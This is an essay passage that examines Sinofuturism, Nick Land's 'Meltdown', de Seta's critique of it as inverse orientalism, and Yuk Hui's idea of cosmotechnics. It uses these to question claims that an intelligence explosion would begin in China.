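This way of thinking is now called Sinofuturism. In *Sinofuturism as Inverse Orientalism*, de Seta traces the term to a 2003 essay by Steve Goodman, a musician in the same circle. In *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* (2017), Hui defines it as the belief that China can import Western science and technology without resistance, while in the West political correctness slows every important invention.

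"Meltdown" is closer to a prose poem than a forecast, but people have found an argument in it. The host of the podcast Other Life takes the argument to be, roughly, that capital behaves like an intelligence with its own aims, that it develops fastest where morality constrains it least, and that China lacks the West's moral constraints. He considers Land strikingly prescient, though he also has a counter-hypothesis about whether China will keep its special place.

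Land deserves some credit for predicting that a boom around China would provoke "neo-mercantilist panic reactions" in Europe and America, a fair description of some recent tariffs. However, China's economy was already growing by more than 10 percent a year when he wrote, and he gave no dates.

The premise about constraints is weaker. China made Baidu wait about six months for permission to release a chatbot, while the White House asked Congress in March 2026 not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. If a lack of restraint decided which country leads, the United States would currently fit Land's Neo-China better than China does. A shortage of chips also holds Chinese developers back more than restraint does.

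De Seta objects to the form of the claim. Edward Said used "orientalism" for the Western habit of describing Asia in terms that suited the West, typically as a place stuck in the past. The anthropologist Johannes Fabian called one part of this the "denial of coevalness", a refusal to treat other people as living in one's own time. De Seta argues that Sinofuturists do this in reverse, by putting China in the future. Either way, Chinese people don't get to take part in the present as equals. Western writers described Japan as the future in much the same way in the late 1980s, and Japan lost its lead in memory chips shortly afterwards.

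The phrase "China is the future" is as ambiguous as "begin in the West". Conn and de Seta note in *Sinofuturism(s)* that it can mean that China will be a huge market, that it will dominate the world, or that other countries will copy its government. None of these implies that an intelligence explosion would start in China.

Sinofuturism is therefore mostly the claim about Western civilisation in reverse. Sinofuturists expect China to be first because it is unrestrained, much as others expect the West to be first because it is free. Both groups attribute a single trait to a whole civilisation and assume that it is what matters for invention. A forecast can be a projection, or have Christian origins, and still be true, and de Seta himself calls his criticism a warning rather than a veto. But a claim about China needs the same kind of evidence as a claim about the West, and Land's line doesn't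 include any.

### Hui and the single ladder

Hui objects to an assumption that both sides share, that there is one path of technological progress and societies are at different points along it. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) sets out two opposing claims. The first is that technology is universal among humans, a way of extending our memory and our limbs. The second is that every technology depends on a particular picture of the universe, so there are many technologies rather than one. He develops the second claim under the name "cosmotechnics", which he defines as the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities such as crafts and art.

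Hui's Chinese example pairs *dao*, the way things naturally go, with *qi*, a tool. In the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist text, a butcher named Pao Ding says he has used the same knife for nineteen years and it is still sharp. Ordinary butchers wear out their knives by hacking through bone. Pao Ding follows the natural gaps in the animal, so his blade meets almost no resistance. The duke who hears this says it has taught him how to live. Hui concludes that, in this tradition, people perfect a technique by following the *dao* rather than by using a better tool.

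If technologies differ in this way, it is a mistake to ask which civilisation is ahead. In an interview with Elaste, Hui applies this to the Needham question. If China and Europe were developing in different directions, China didn't fail to reach modern science, because it wasn't heading there. A race to the singularity would likewise be one culture's idea of where history is going. In Hui and Gardels' *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, Hui tells the editor of Noema magazine that he opposes everyone converging on "a quintessentially Western singularity" and wants many starting points instead.

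This is a proposal for the future, though readers can easily mistake it for a description of China today. In his 2025 essay, Hui says that East and West are developing the same technology, with the same aim of domination, and can no longer be told apart. He dismisses talk of a "clash of civilizations" as a cliché that misdescribes two powers doing the same thing. So on his account there is currently a single race, though he thinks nobody should be running it.

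Nathan Gardels, the Noema editor, asked Hui what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, when its main products so far seem to be gene-edited babies and mass surveillance. Hui answered that a better surveillance algorithm or a faster phone network belongs to the same technological culture as everything else, and that the real question is whether Chinese thought could produce a new idea of progress. This answer is consistent, but it leaves him without a modern example. He had already conceded in 2017 that what he had written wasn't yet enough for a programme.

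The closest AI comes to an example may be the Chinese researchers who expect that a machine will need a body to reach human-level intelligence. They are taking a different route to AGI, but if they succeed, people will compare their machines with American ones on the same tasks. The same goes for Hui's comparison of medical traditions. Chinese and Western doctors may understand the body quite differently, but a patient can still ask which treatment works.

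The interviewer for Elaste raised a harder problem, that a society which resists technological change falls behind even today. Hui would prefer not to call such a society "behind". But an intelligence explosion in California or Hangzhou would also affect countries that had chosen another path. Hui's own account of history supports this objection. He writes that superior technology allowed the West to defeat China and Japan in the nineteenth century, and having a different idea of progress did not protect either of them.
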